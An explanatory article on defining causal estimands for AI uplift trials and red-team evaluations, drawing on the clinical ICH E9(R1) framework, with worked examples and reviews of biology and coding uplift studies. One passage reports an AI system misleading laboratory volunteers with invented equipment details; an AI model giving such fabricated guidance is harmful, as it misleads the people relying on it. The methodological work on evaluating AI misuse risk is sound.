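# Pre-specifying causal estimands in AI uplift and red-team evaluations

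## What is an estimand, and why would an AI evaluation need one?

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is designed to estimate. In a drug trial, it might be the average difference that a new painkiller makes to patients' pain after twelve weeks. In an AI evaluation, it might be the average difference that access to the system makes to people's performance on a task, or the chance that an attack on the system succeeds. Statisticians use the word to distinguish the target of a study from the method of analysis and the resulting number. Writers on AI evaluation have used it since 2024, as companies and governments increasingly consult studies of human performance before they release or regulate a model.

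Suppose two teams test the same language model to measure how much it helps beginners with laboratory work. The first team gives half its participants the model and the other half a textbook, then grades their written plans. The second gives everyone a search engine, gives half of them the model as well, and counts how many complete the procedure in the lab. The first team reports an uplift of 25 percentage points, and the second reports 3. Neither team has made a mistake. The first figure measures how much better people plan with the model than with a textbook, while the second measures how much the model adds to web search when people carry out the procedure. The data cannot settle which figure is the model's real uplift.

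Published studies diverge in a similar way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had large language models (LLMs) with novices who had ordinary internet access, on biology tasks done at a computer. It found a large benefit, with average accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared LLM access with internet access on hands-on laboratory tasks, and found no clear difference between the groups on a micropipetting exercise (P = 0.36). The two studies differ in more than their tasks, so the choice of outcome can't explain the whole gap. But results also varied between tests within the computer-based study. On one virology test, the novices with LLMs scored 0.277 and the control group scored 0.051. On a long-form virology test, they scored 0.534 against the control group's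 0.582, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Target, method and number

Causal studies usually state their target in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has two: Y(1), the result they would get with the AI system, and Y(0), the result they would get without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which can't be observed because each person attempts the task in only one condition. A study can instead target the average effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over everyone in that population. This is the mean score if everyone had access minus the mean score if no one did.

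Take an invented population of four people, with scores out of ten:

| Person | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| D | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Mean | 5 | 7 | +2 |

If the estimand is the average effect over all four people, its value is 2 points. A real team sees only half the table. It assigns two people to the AI system at random and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. This procedure is the estimator, and its result is the estimate. The estimate is 1.0 if A and B get the system, −0.5 if A and C do, and 4.5 if B and D do. The estimates average exactly 2 over the six possible draws, which makes the estimator unbiased, but the estimate from any single draw can still be far from 2.

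Larger samples reduce that kind of error, but they don't help when evaluators are estimating different effects. A and C, who score lowest unaided, gain 4.5 points on average, while B and D lose 0.5. If one evaluator recruits from the first pair and another from the second, they will disagree about whether the system helps, and more data will make each more confident.

### What drug regulators worked out

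Clinical trials had this problem long before AI evaluations did. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common technical rules, addressed it in a 2019 guideline, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, known as E9(R1). The guideline's stated concern was that readers would misunderstand a reported "treatment effect".

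The original E9 guideline told trialists to follow the intention-to-treat principle, which means analysing every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. This protects the balance that randomisation creates. It also means the trial estimates the effect of assigning a treatment, and ICH came to doubt that this was always the most useful effect for doctors and regulators to know. Trialists had also been treating two different situations as "missing data". If a cancer patient switches to another drug, trialists can still measure her outcome, but they must decide how to count it. If the trial closes before a patient's outcome has occurred, the problem is purely statistical. ICH called the switch an intercurrent event, meaning something that happens after treatment starts and changes what the outcome measurement means or whether it exists. Trialists must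 decide how to handle such events when they define the trial's question.

The remedy is a fixed order of work. Planners start from the trial's objective, turn it into an estimand, choose an estimator to suit, and only then compute an estimate. Sensitivity analyses afterwards test how far the answer depends on the estimator's assumptions, and they keep the same estimand. Five attributes together define that estimand. An invented trial of a painkiller shows them at work:

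| Attribute | In the painkiller trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment | The new tablet added to usual care, compared with a placebo added to usual care |
| Population | Adults with chronic knee pain from osteoarthritis |
| Outcome variable | Change in a 0–10 pain score after twelve weeks |
| Intercurrent events | Taking extra painkillers: count the pain score regardless |
| Population-level summary | Difference between the two groups' mean changes |

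The choice made in the fourth row can change the size of the effect. Suppose pain falls by 3.0 points on the tablet and by 2.5 on placebo, partly because many placebo patients also took ibuprofen. The tablet's effect regardless of ibuprofen use is 0.5 points. If no extra painkillers had been available, the falls might have been 2.8 and 1.0, an effect of 1.8 points. ICH accepts that either effect may be the right one to estimate, depending on the setting, and describes five strategies for stating the choice. It asks planners to choose before they design the trial, because the choice determines which data they must collect.

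The last row also matters, as the computer-based biology study shows. Its headline result is that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval given for that figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer in one group by the odds in the other. The ratio of the two accuracy rates, 17% and 5%, is about 3.4, and the difference between them is 12 percentage points. These three figures describe the same result on different scales, so comparing the 4.16 with a percentage-point difference from another trial tells a reader nothing.

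The US Food and Drug Administration issued the guideline as guidance for industry in 2021, under the title *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. In 2025, however, six years after the guideline was adopted, members of a working group on its implementation were still compiling a list of topics that needed clarification (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*).

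### Uplift studies, red teams and registered plans

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to an AI system, or use of it, changes people's performance on a task relative to a control group. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, 15 of which were randomised controlled trials. The median sample was 110 people. The potential outcomes above apply directly to this design.

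In a red-team evaluation, testers or automated agents deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. The result is a catalogue of failures or an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals they achieved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, correctly notes that red-teaming does not randomise people and so yields no estimate of AI's effect on human performance. However, a team that runs the same attacks with a safeguard switched on and then off is also comparing two potential outcomes of an attack, so it needs a defined estimand just as much as an uplift study does.

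A pre-registration is a time-stamped record of a study's questions and plans, which the team files, often on a public registry, before it collects or sees the data. A statistical analysis plan sets out the calculation in detail, including the model, the exclusions and the handling of missing values. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that teams publish both the protocol and the analysis plan, keep a version history and report every departure. A team can have a pre-registration and an analysis plan without defining its estimand. For example, it can register its outcome and its regression but leave open whether the coefficient applies to everyone who was offered the AI system or only to the people who used it.

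The word "uplift" does not specify an estimand, because leading organisations use it for very different things. *Principles and Guidelines* compared one document from each of four organisations. RAND, a research institute, applied the term to any increase in human performance that comes from AI access, which means comparing a person with AI to a person without it. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tied uplift studies to the question of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, which narrows both the tasks and the people. Anthropic had a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom used the word, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no person in the comparison. These documents date from 2024 and 2025, and usage may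 have changed since.

The term "uplift" also presumes an improvement, which some trials don't show, so Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer. "Treatment effect" is the neutral alternative.

The practitioners they interviewed described several sources of this confusion. Some studies let control groups use basic internet search, while others gave them human experts or alternative software. One interviewee said that safety studies often conflate how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would do some years after a model's release, once they had become much better at using such tools. Another complained that model cards, the technical summaries that developers publish with a model, often leave readers unsure whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or completed an intensive planning exercise. Without such details, nobody outside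 the study can work out what it estimated.

### From clinical trials to AI evaluation

The guideline's first adaptation to AI was for benchmarks, the fixed test sets on which developers score models. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) replaces the five attributes with four, which are the population of cases the evaluation should cover, how evaluators obtain and clean the data, the metric, and how they aggregate it. Treatment is not among the four because a benchmark score usually describes how well a model performs, not what would happen without the model. This makes the estimand descriptive, so using the framework for uplift trials requires restoring the causal comparison.

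Binette and Reiter's main example is a small experiment on house prices. The data cover 20,640 census block groups in California, and the aim is to predict the median house value in each from eight features. They drew 2,000 block groups at random and trained two models on them, a linear regression and a shallow decision tree. They scored each model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains the model on all but one example, records the squared error on the example left out, repeats this for every example, and averages the errors. They repeated the whole procedure 50,000 times and checked each result against the models' true error over all of California.

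The tree is much better than the regression, with a typical error of about $74,000 against $200,000. Cross-validation looks accurate on average. It estimated the regression's mean squared error at 4.00, when the true value was 4.02, and the tree's at 0.553, which matched the true value to three digits. Yet it picked the worse of the two trained models in 75.3% of the replications. When the goal was to compare the methods' average performance, rather than the particular models trained on one sample, it still picked wrongly 66% of the time.

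An estimator with lopsided errors can be right on average but wrong most of the time. A few block groups have extreme features, such as a huge average number of occupants, and a sample of 2,000 can easily miss them. The regression then fits the ordinary places well and scores well in cross-validation, but it predicts house values in the negative millions of dollars for some places outside the sample. Since cross-validation ranked the regression first in about two thirds of the samples, the high average of 4.00 must come from the remaining third, where the estimated error was enormous. The estimates in the four-person table also averaged out to the truth, but in both cases the average doesn't help a team with a single draw.

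Stating the estimand exposes the problem because the evaluator must write "all California block groups" next to "mean squared error" and ask whether 2,000 random examples are enough to estimate that error for that population. Binette and Reiter suggest estimating the error separately for city and rural areas, sampling unusual places more heavily, or checking predictions against common sense, such as the fact that no house has a negative price.

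Their simpler example comes from a test of whether language models follow formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b beat Mistral 7b on easy questions, 88% to 80%, but lost on hard ones, 36% to 45%. Which model scores higher overall depends on the mix of questions, so if a benchmark's compilers never define the population of questions, their selection can decide the ranking by accident.

Binette and Reiter deliberately simplified their examples, and a careful analyst who plotted the housing data would have spotted the outliers without any framework. The examples show that a respectable method can fail when nobody has matched it to a target. The paper did not test whether evaluators who adopt the framework make fewer such mistakes.

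Since then, the idea has moved towards trials with human participants. *Principles and Guidelines* defines an estimand as a quantity fixed before data collection, with a stated population, treatment, comparator and outcome, and warns that a team without one can shift between effects after seeing the results. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations on estimands for trials in which people use an algorithm's advice repeatedly. One of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* departs from the clinical framework by treating the effect among people who comply with their assignment as a "sensitivity check" on the effect of being assigned AI access. In the clinical framework, a sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions but keeps the same estimand, whereas these are two different estimands, as the paper's glossary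 recognises. The paper also notes that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a good uplift study should produce a rich record, with several well-defined measurements during a protocol, instead of a statistical test of whether uplift occurred. It also proposes that the meaning of uplift could vary with the scenario. For a low-skilled lone attacker with few resources, uplift might mean being able to complete the protocol with poor reagents and no new equipment. Most of this is compatible with estimands. A study can have several estimands, an estimand need not be a yes-or-no verdict, and a definition tied to a particular attacker already specifies part of one. The stronger objection concerns what averages leave out. Volunteers in that study's AI group were misled when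 the system invented details about the laboratory's equipment, and the researchers learned of it by watching them work.

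## How is the causal quantity of an uplift study defined?

An evaluator planning an uplift study specifies the same five attributes as a drug trialist. The treatment usually takes the most work, because a developer can change a language model during the study and anyone with a browser, including participants in the control group, can open a rival model. In a drug trial, the tablet stays the same throughout, and patients in the placebo group can rarely get it elsewhere.

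### The treatment

The team has to decide whether the treatment is access to the AI system or use of it. It can assign access at random, but participants decide whether to use the system. Randomisation therefore lets the team estimate the effect of access directly, while estimating the effect of use requires further assumptions. The effect of access is relevant to a developer releasing a model, because many people who are given access will ignore it. A biosecurity official worried about one person determined to use the model needs to know the effect of use.

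Paskov and colleagues describe a model by its name and also by its system prompt (the standing instructions that it receives), safety filters and connected tools, since a change to any of these can alter the results. The safeguards matter most. Suppose novices complete a task 20% of the time with web search alone, 24% when they also have the released model, and 38% when they have a version without safeguards. The uplift is 4 percentage points for the product as most people will find it, and 18 points if the safeguards fail. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first measures a model's capabilities as fully as it can, and then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. A team whose trial informs the capability judgement should switch the safeguards off.

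The description of the treatment should also include any training. If only the AI group is trained in prompting, the trial estimates the combined effect of the model and the training. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this as a threat to validity. It also recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for controls. A team may still choose the model plus training as its treatment, but then it should explain why the people it worries about would have had that training.

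### The comparator

ICH counts the comparator as part of the treatment. AI trials need to specify it separately because the possible comparators differ so much. *Principles and Guidelines* lists unaided performance, performance with an older tool and performance with a different AI system. It also cautions against the word "baseline", which some writers use for the control group and others for the same participants' scores before the trial.

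The table below shows three contrasts, where Y(·) is a person's result with the tools named in brackets. It uses invented success rates of 5% with no tools, 12% with the web, 24% with the web and an older model, and 30% with the web and the new model.

| Comparator | Contrast | Difference | Ratio | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | E[Y(web + new)] − E[Y(none)] | 25 points | 6.0 | Whether to allow any aids at all, as in an exam |
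| Internet without language models | E[Y(web + new)] − E[Y(web)] | 18 points | 2.5 | Whether language models have made a dangerous task easy enough to require safeguards |
| Internet with older models | E[Y(web + new)] − E[Y(web + old)] | 6 points | 1.25 | Whether releasing this model adds to what people can already do |

Comparing AI users with a control group that has no tools has little bearing on a release decision, because nearly everyone a developer worries about has internet access. Both biology studies described earlier gave their control groups internet access.

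Some developers have already chosen a comparator in their published safety rules, though their trials may not match it. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This comparator is close to the one in the second row of the table. A trial that gives controls an older chatbot can't show whether a model has crossed this threshold, even if the trial is well run. In a trial with an internet-only control group, the team would have to block chatbots and AI-written search answers to approximate the web of 2021. The same framework measures the acceleration of AI research against OpenAI researchers' own baseline in 2024, so the two thresholds need different comparators.

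A fixed comparator and one that moves with the technology both have drawbacks. If the comparator stays at 2021, every capable model will show large uplift, even one whose withdrawal would change nothing because people could use its rivals. If the comparator is always the previous model, small steps can hide a large total. For example, five releases that each add 4 points would all stay under a limit of 10 points per release, but together they would add 20. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A team with enough participants can avoid choosing between the two comparators by running three arms (the web alone, the web plus an older model, and the web plus the new model) and defining an estimand for each comparison.

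### Population, outcome and summary

The population should be the people the decision concerns, who are rarely the people who sign up. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends describing them by their expertise in the subject and their experience with AI. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which includes a biology undergraduate but not most people who would answer a general advertisement. In misuse studies, teams can't recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins such as students. Applying the result to real attackers requires an assumption about how similar the two groups are, and a larger sample of students won't test that assumption.

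An outcome consists of a task, a time limit and a scoring rule. The time limit alone can determine whether a study finds uplift. Suppose 60% of people with AI finish a task within a day, against 30% of those without it, but 80% of both groups finish within a week. The uplift is 30 percentage points after a day and zero after a week, so the team needs to know how much time a real attacker would have. *Principles and Guidelines* tells teams to name a single primary outcome, or a composite with registered weights, and to state in advance how large an effect would matter in practice.

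The population-level summary turns individual outcomes into one comparison. In the earlier table of four people, AI raises the mean score by 2 points. If the pass mark is 8, only person D passes without AI and only person C passes with it, so the pass rate stays at 25%. If the pass mark is 6, the pass rate rises from 50% to 100%. The mean suits tasks where any progress is valuable. If a nearly finished product is useless, the pass rate is the better summary, provided that the pass mark is set at the point where the product starts to work.

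Differences and ratios can also rank results in opposite orders. An increase from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only 20 successes per 1,000 attempts. An increase from 40% to 60% multiplies the rate by 1.5 but adds 200. Anyone estimating how many more attacks would succeed needs the difference and the number of attempts. A ratio is easier to write into a policy, but it can look alarming when hardly anyone succeeds without AI.

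### Events after the study starts

ICH allows a different strategy for each intercurrent event. The European edition of the guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), presents all five strategies with clinical examples.

| Strategy | How the team treats the event | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the outcome whether or not the event occurs | Counting a patient's result even if she took extra medication |
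| Hypothetical | Uses the outcome the person would have had in a stated scenario without the event | The effect if extra medication had not been available |
| Composite variable | Makes the event part of the outcome | Counting a patient who stops because of toxicity as a failure |
| While on treatment | Uses outcomes up to the event | Relief of symptoms before a terminally ill patient dies |
| Principal stratum | Limits the population to people who would, or would not, have the event | The effect among patients who can tolerate the drug |

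In an uplift study where participants can choose how to work, the most common event is that they don't use the AI system. Under a treatment policy strategy, the team counts everyone in the AI group and treats ignoring the system as one of the things people do when they have access. A principal stratum strategy limits the question to people who would use the system if they had it. A hypothetical strategy targets the effect if everyone had used the system, but that target is vague until the team says why everyone would have used it. People who use a system because someone pays them may get less out of it than people who use it because they like it. ICH makes the same point about the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that none is available or that the patient doesn't need any.

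Secret AI use by controls raises a similar problem. A treatment policy strategy keeps their results, which changes the comparator from "the web" to "the web and whatever AI people use despite a ban". That comparator may be realistic, but it no longer gives the contrast in the second row of the comparator table. A hypothetical strategy restores that contrast by targeting the results that controls would have had if the team had blocked every language model. A composite strategy is a poor fit because recording every control who cheats as a failure will fail some people who could have completed the task with the web alone, and so exaggerate the uplift. The European Medicines Agency's edition of the guideline requires a failure score to reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient, and breaking a rule doesn't show that a participant lacked the ability.

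The earlier distinction between intercurrent events and missing data applies to dropout. Giving up on the task is an intercurrent event, but withdrawing from the study is not, according to ICH, though a participant may have given up before withdrawing. A composite strategy would count giving up as failure, which makes sense because an attacker who abandons a project has failed. It doesn't suit someone who leaves because of flu, whose result is missing. Teams therefore need to record why people leave. A while-on-treatment strategy would instead count progress up to the point of leaving, such as the number of steps completed. It can mislead if one group tends to leave sooner than the other, because the team would be comparing progress over different lengths of time.

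Excluding participants who give up changes the measured uplift. Suppose 30 of 100 people with AI succeed and 10 give up, while 20 of 100 controls succeed and 25 give up. If the team counts giving up as failure, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Among those who stayed to the end, 33% of the AI group and 27% of the controls succeeded, an uplift of under 7 points. When struggling controls leave, the remaining control group is more skilled, which makes the effect of AI look smaller. *Principles and Guidelines* describes this situation but wrongly says that it inflates the apparent effect.

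Teams must also choose how to handle a model update in the middle of a study. If the update reaches all users at once, the comparison between the groups can remain valid, but Paskov and colleagues point out that the study then estimates the effect of a changing system over a certain period. This is a treatment policy strategy, and it may suit a study of an ordinary commercial product. A team that wants the effect of one particular version can use a hypothetical strategy, which targets the result that would have occurred if the developer had not updated the model. It could also stop counting progress at the update, as long as it does so for both groups at the same time. The simplest solution is to persuade the developer to freeze the version. Under the European Medicines Agency's edition, teams that did not foresee the update should explain how their response changes the estimand, and normally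 amend the protocol.

### A stable treatment and no interference

The notation Y(1) and Y(0) relies on two assumptions, together called the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The first is that the treatment has no hidden versions that would give the same person different results. If half the AI group gets a model that runs code and the other half gets one that refuses to, Y(1) has no single value for anyone. The second is that a person's result does not depend on anyone else's assignment.

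Colleagues break the no-interference assumption whenever they share what an AI system has told them. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time if nobody in their team has AI, 26% if only a teammate has it, and 30% if they have it themselves. A study that randomises individuals within teams will compare 30% with 26% and find an uplift of 4 percentage points, while one that randomises whole teams will compare 30% with 20% and find 10. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the group within which people influence one another. Researchers should also name that unit in the estimand, since giving AI to one member of a group and giving it to the whole group are different treatments.

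### One trial, several effects

A hypothetical trial shows how these choices affect the numbers. A team randomly assigns 100 people to AI access and 100 to web search without AI, and counts how many complete a task. In the AI arm, 40 people ignore the system, and in the control arm, 10 secretly use a language model.

| Arm | Used AI | Did not use AI | Whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI access | 24 of 60 succeed (40%) | 6 of 40 succeed (15%) | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) |
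| Control | 4 of 10 succeed (40%) | 16 of 90 succeed (17.8%) | 20 of 100 succeed (20%) |

The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone in one arm with everyone in the other. It is 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. This is the effect of assigning access, and it handles both non-use and secret use with a treatment policy strategy.

The complier average causal effect is the effect of use among people who use AI if and only if the team assigns it to them. The team can't identify these people individually, because it sees each person in only one arm. It can work out how many there are and how well they did:

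1. Ten controls used AI despite the ban. Randomisation makes the arms alike on average, so about ten people in the AI arm would also have used it whatever their assignment. Statisticians call such people always-takers.
2. Forty people in the AI arm ignored the system. About forty controls would have done the same, and these are never-takers.
3. That leaves 100 − 10 − 40 = 50 compliers in each arm.
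4. The 60 users in the AI arm are 50 compliers and 10 always-takers. Always-takers had 4 successes in the control arm, so about 4 of the 24 successes here are theirs. The compliers had the other 20, a success rate of 40%.
5. The 90 non-users in the control arm are 50 compliers and 40 never-takers. Never-takers had 6 successes in the AI arm, so about 6 of the 16 successes here are theirs. The compliers had the other 10, a success rate of 20%.

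The complier effect is therefore 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.0. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the arms also gives 20 points: 0.10 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.20. This works because always-takers and never-takers behave the same way in both arms, so the whole gap of ten successes must come from the fifty compliers.

Comparing the people who used AI in the AI arm with those who didn't in the control arm mixes the effect of AI with a difference between the two groups, a problem statisticians call confounding. The comparison gives 40% − 17.8% ≈ 22 points, or a ratio of 2.25. But the control group includes the 40 never-takers, and the AI group doesn't. Never-takers succeed only 15% of the time, so they lower the control rate from the compliers' 20% to 17.8%. The error here is only about 2 points because the never-takers are only slightly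 weaker than the compliers. If they were experts who saw no need for help, they would raise the control rate, and the comparison would understate the effect of AI.

This comparison is also a per-protocol analysis if the study's rules required the AI group to use the system. If the rules only offered access, people who ignored the system broke no rule, and a per-protocol analysis excludes only the ten secret users. The effect is then 30% − 17.8% = 12 points, or a ratio of 1.7. So "per-protocol" can mean different quantities even within a single trial. The European Medicines Agency's edition says it may be impossible to construct a relevant estimand that matches a per-protocol analysis, because the analysis may not compare similar people. The complier effect avoids this problem by defining its population by what people would do under either assignment.

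### What the complier effect assumes

The calculation requires random assignment, a stable treatment and no interference. Assignment must also change the share of people who use AI, as it does here by 50 percentage points. The calculation also requires two further assumptions that are harder to defend.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that assignment affects results only through the use of AI. A trial violates it if the AI group gets useful training, or if controls are discouraged by learning that they won't have the system. Suppose a lesson on planning raises success by 3 points across the AI arm, whether or not people use the system. Then only 7 of the 10 points come from using AI, and the complier effect is 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 points instead of 20.

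The definition of "use" can violate the same assumption. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests, as an example, that a participant complies if they use the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Under that rule, someone who uses it for half the tasks counts as a non-user, even though the tool may well have helped them. The calculation would then attribute their gains to the compliers and overstate the complier effect. A lower cut-off, such as any use at all, makes a violation less likely, but it groups participants who asked one question with those who used the tool constantly for a week.

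Monotonicity is the assumption that nobody does the opposite of what the team assigns. A participant who would avoid the study's monitored chatbot if offered it, but would open a private account if denied it, violates this assumption. Such people are probably uncommon, though logging every conversation might lead a few participants to behave this way. Secret use can also violate the assumption of a stable treatment. If the ten secret users in the control group used a weaker free model, they had a different treatment from the sixty official users, and no single "effect of use" applies to both groups.

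### A twofold threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' chance of success. The same trial supports different verdicts:

| Comparison | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | At least twofold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | No |
| Compliers | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | Yes, exactly |
| AI-arm users against control non-users | 40% | 17.8% | 2.25 | Yes |

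The last comparison is confounded, so it shouldn't be used to decide anything. The other two are both legitimate effects, and a developer who hadn't chosen between them in advance could pick the one that gave the verdict it preferred. Sampling error adds uncertainty. With 100 people per arm, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the intention-to-treat ratio runs from 0.9 to 2.5, so a real trial with these counts couldn't establish whether access helps or whether it doubles the success rate.

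A hypothetical strategy for secret use instead compares access with a control group that had no AI. If using AI never turned a success into a failure, between zero and four of the ten secret users would have succeeded without it. The control arm's success rate would then have been between 16% and 20%, and the effect of access would be between 10 and 14 percentage points. The ratio would be at most 1.9, still below the threshold. The effect if everyone had used AI is much harder to estimate, because the 40 never-takers might have had anywhere from 6 to 40 successes if they had used it.

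The complier effect may not apply to a determined attacker, even though such a person would certainly use the system. An attacker who seeks out AI whatever the rules say resembles an always-taker more than a complier. Always-takers use AI in both arms, so the trial provides no estimate of what it does for them. Applying the compliers' 20 points to attackers assumes that the two groups benefit equally. If a team prevented secret use altogether, the people who would have cheated would become compliers, and the estimate would include them.

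The intention-to-treat effect can be misleading when a developer wants to show that a model is safe, because non-use and contamination usually shrink it. In an ordinary drug trial, the sponsor hopes to find a benefit and so has a reason to prevent both. A developer claiming "no meaningful uplift" has the opposite incentive. If the complier effect stays at 20 points but only 30% of the AI group uses the system, against 10% of controls, the intention-to-treat effect falls to 4 points. The developer could therefore get a reassuring result by recruiting people who don't use the model. The European Medicines Agency's edition describes the same danger in trials designed to show that two drugs are equivalent, and suggests estimands that directly address the events that make the groups look alike. Uplift studies that support safety claims should follow this advice, and at least report how many people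 used AI in each arm.

### What the 2026 guidelines require

In *Principles and Guidelines*, the definition of an estimand includes the population, treatment, comparator, outcome and any conditioning variables, which are characteristics that limit the effect to a subgroup. The paper makes intention-to-treat the primary analysis and says researchers should report the effect of assignment separately from the effect among people who used the system. It also gives a template for the claim a researcher should be able to make: in a stated population and task, assignment to a stated form of AI access, compared with a stated alternative, caused an estimated change in a human outcome over a stated period, with a confidence interval.

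The definition omits two of ICH's five attributes, the intercurrent events and the population-level summary. A team could satisfy it without saying how it will treat secret AI use, or whether "twofold" refers to probabilities or odds. In the invented trial, the ratio of probabilities for compliers is 2.0 and the odds ratio is 2.7. Other parts of the document partly address these omissions by recommending that teams track AI use and report effects in their original units. But none of the 33 guidelines is specifically about defining an estimand, and the glossary entry refers readers to Guideline 1, which is about interpreting p-values.

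The omission may reflect the word's history. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) notes that causal inference researchers used "estimand" for many years before regulators adopted it, and that the two groups' meanings seem to overlap only partly. AI researchers who turn to medicine for help can also end up with the older rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends clinical guidance to uplift researchers because their own field lacked standards for design and reporting. The ICH document it lists is the original E9 guideline from 1998, published two decades before the addendum on estimands.

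A complete statement needs all five attributes, a separate entry for the comparator and the decision that the study will inform. For an invented study of a harmless laboratory exercise, it might read:

> The primary estimand is the probability of completing the exercise with access to the AI system, divided by the probability of completing it without access, in the same population. The population is adults with a first-year university background in biology, no laboratory job, and at least monthly experience with chatbots. The treatment is ten working days of access to one frozen version of the model, with its safeguards off and web search available, after an hour's training in using it. The comparator is ten working days of web search without language models, after an hour's training in searching. A participant succeeds if two graders who do not know the participant's arm both confirm the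 correct product by the end of day ten. The team will count everyone in the AI arm whether or not they used the model. For controls who secretly used a language model, the target is the result they would have had if the study's network had blocked all such models. The team will count anyone who gives up as a failure, and will treat results lost for unrelated reasons, such as illness, as missing data. If the developer changes the model during the study, the target remains the effect of the original version. A secondary estimand is the same ratio among people who would use a language model if and only if they had access through the study. The developer will apply its stricter safeguards if the primary ratio is 2 or more.

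## What did real uplift trials fix in advance, and how much did it matter?

Three studies show how fully evaluators write down their estimands in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, half of them with chatbots. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, timed 16 programmers with and without AI tools. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Its authors doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses at all.

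The table reconstructs each study's main estimand. Entries in plain type are what the researchers stated, and entries in italics are inferences from what they did.

| Attribute | Active Site's novices | METR's developers | Los Alamos pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Internet plus chatbots from three companies, safeguards off | Permission to use any AI tool on a task | Internet plus ChatGPT o1, *with expert help when stuck* |
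| Comparator | Internet with language models blocked and nobody to ask | No generative AI, except whatever search engines use | Internet alone, *with expert help when stuck* |
| Population | Adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience, *free for eight weeks and living near Boston* | *Tasks that experienced developers chose to submit* | *Laboratory employees with no experience at the bench* |
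| Outcome | Completing three core tasks during the study | Time spent on the task, as the developer reports it | Passing each stage, and a confirmed product at the end |
| Intercurrent events | Leaving or breaking the rules: count the result regardless | *Ignoring AI, or using it when forbidden: count regardless. Unfinished tasks: leave out* | *Expert help: count regardless* |
| Summary | Difference in proportions | Ratio of expected times | *Difference in proportions* |

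Active Site's plan follows the ICH framework and numbers its estimands. Readers have to infer most of the fifth row for the other two studies.

### The registered answer on novices

Before the participants began work, Active Site registered its primary outcome, completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model the main stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team registered its statistical analysis plan after the study had started but before the analysts knew who was in which group. The plan defines the primary estimand as the difference between the groups in the proportion of people who complete all three tasks.

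Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62).

These two intervals support different conclusions. When the team chose its sample size, it expected 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, a difference of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.1. The interval for the difference stops at 6.9 points, so the trial is good evidence against a gain as large as the team planned for. The interval for the ratio extends past 2.1, so AI access might still have doubled the success rate. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and when only one control in 15 succeeds, doubling the rate adds few successes. The 6.9-point bound therefore applies to tasks this hard, attempted by novices over eight weeks,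 and shouldn't be applied to easier ones.

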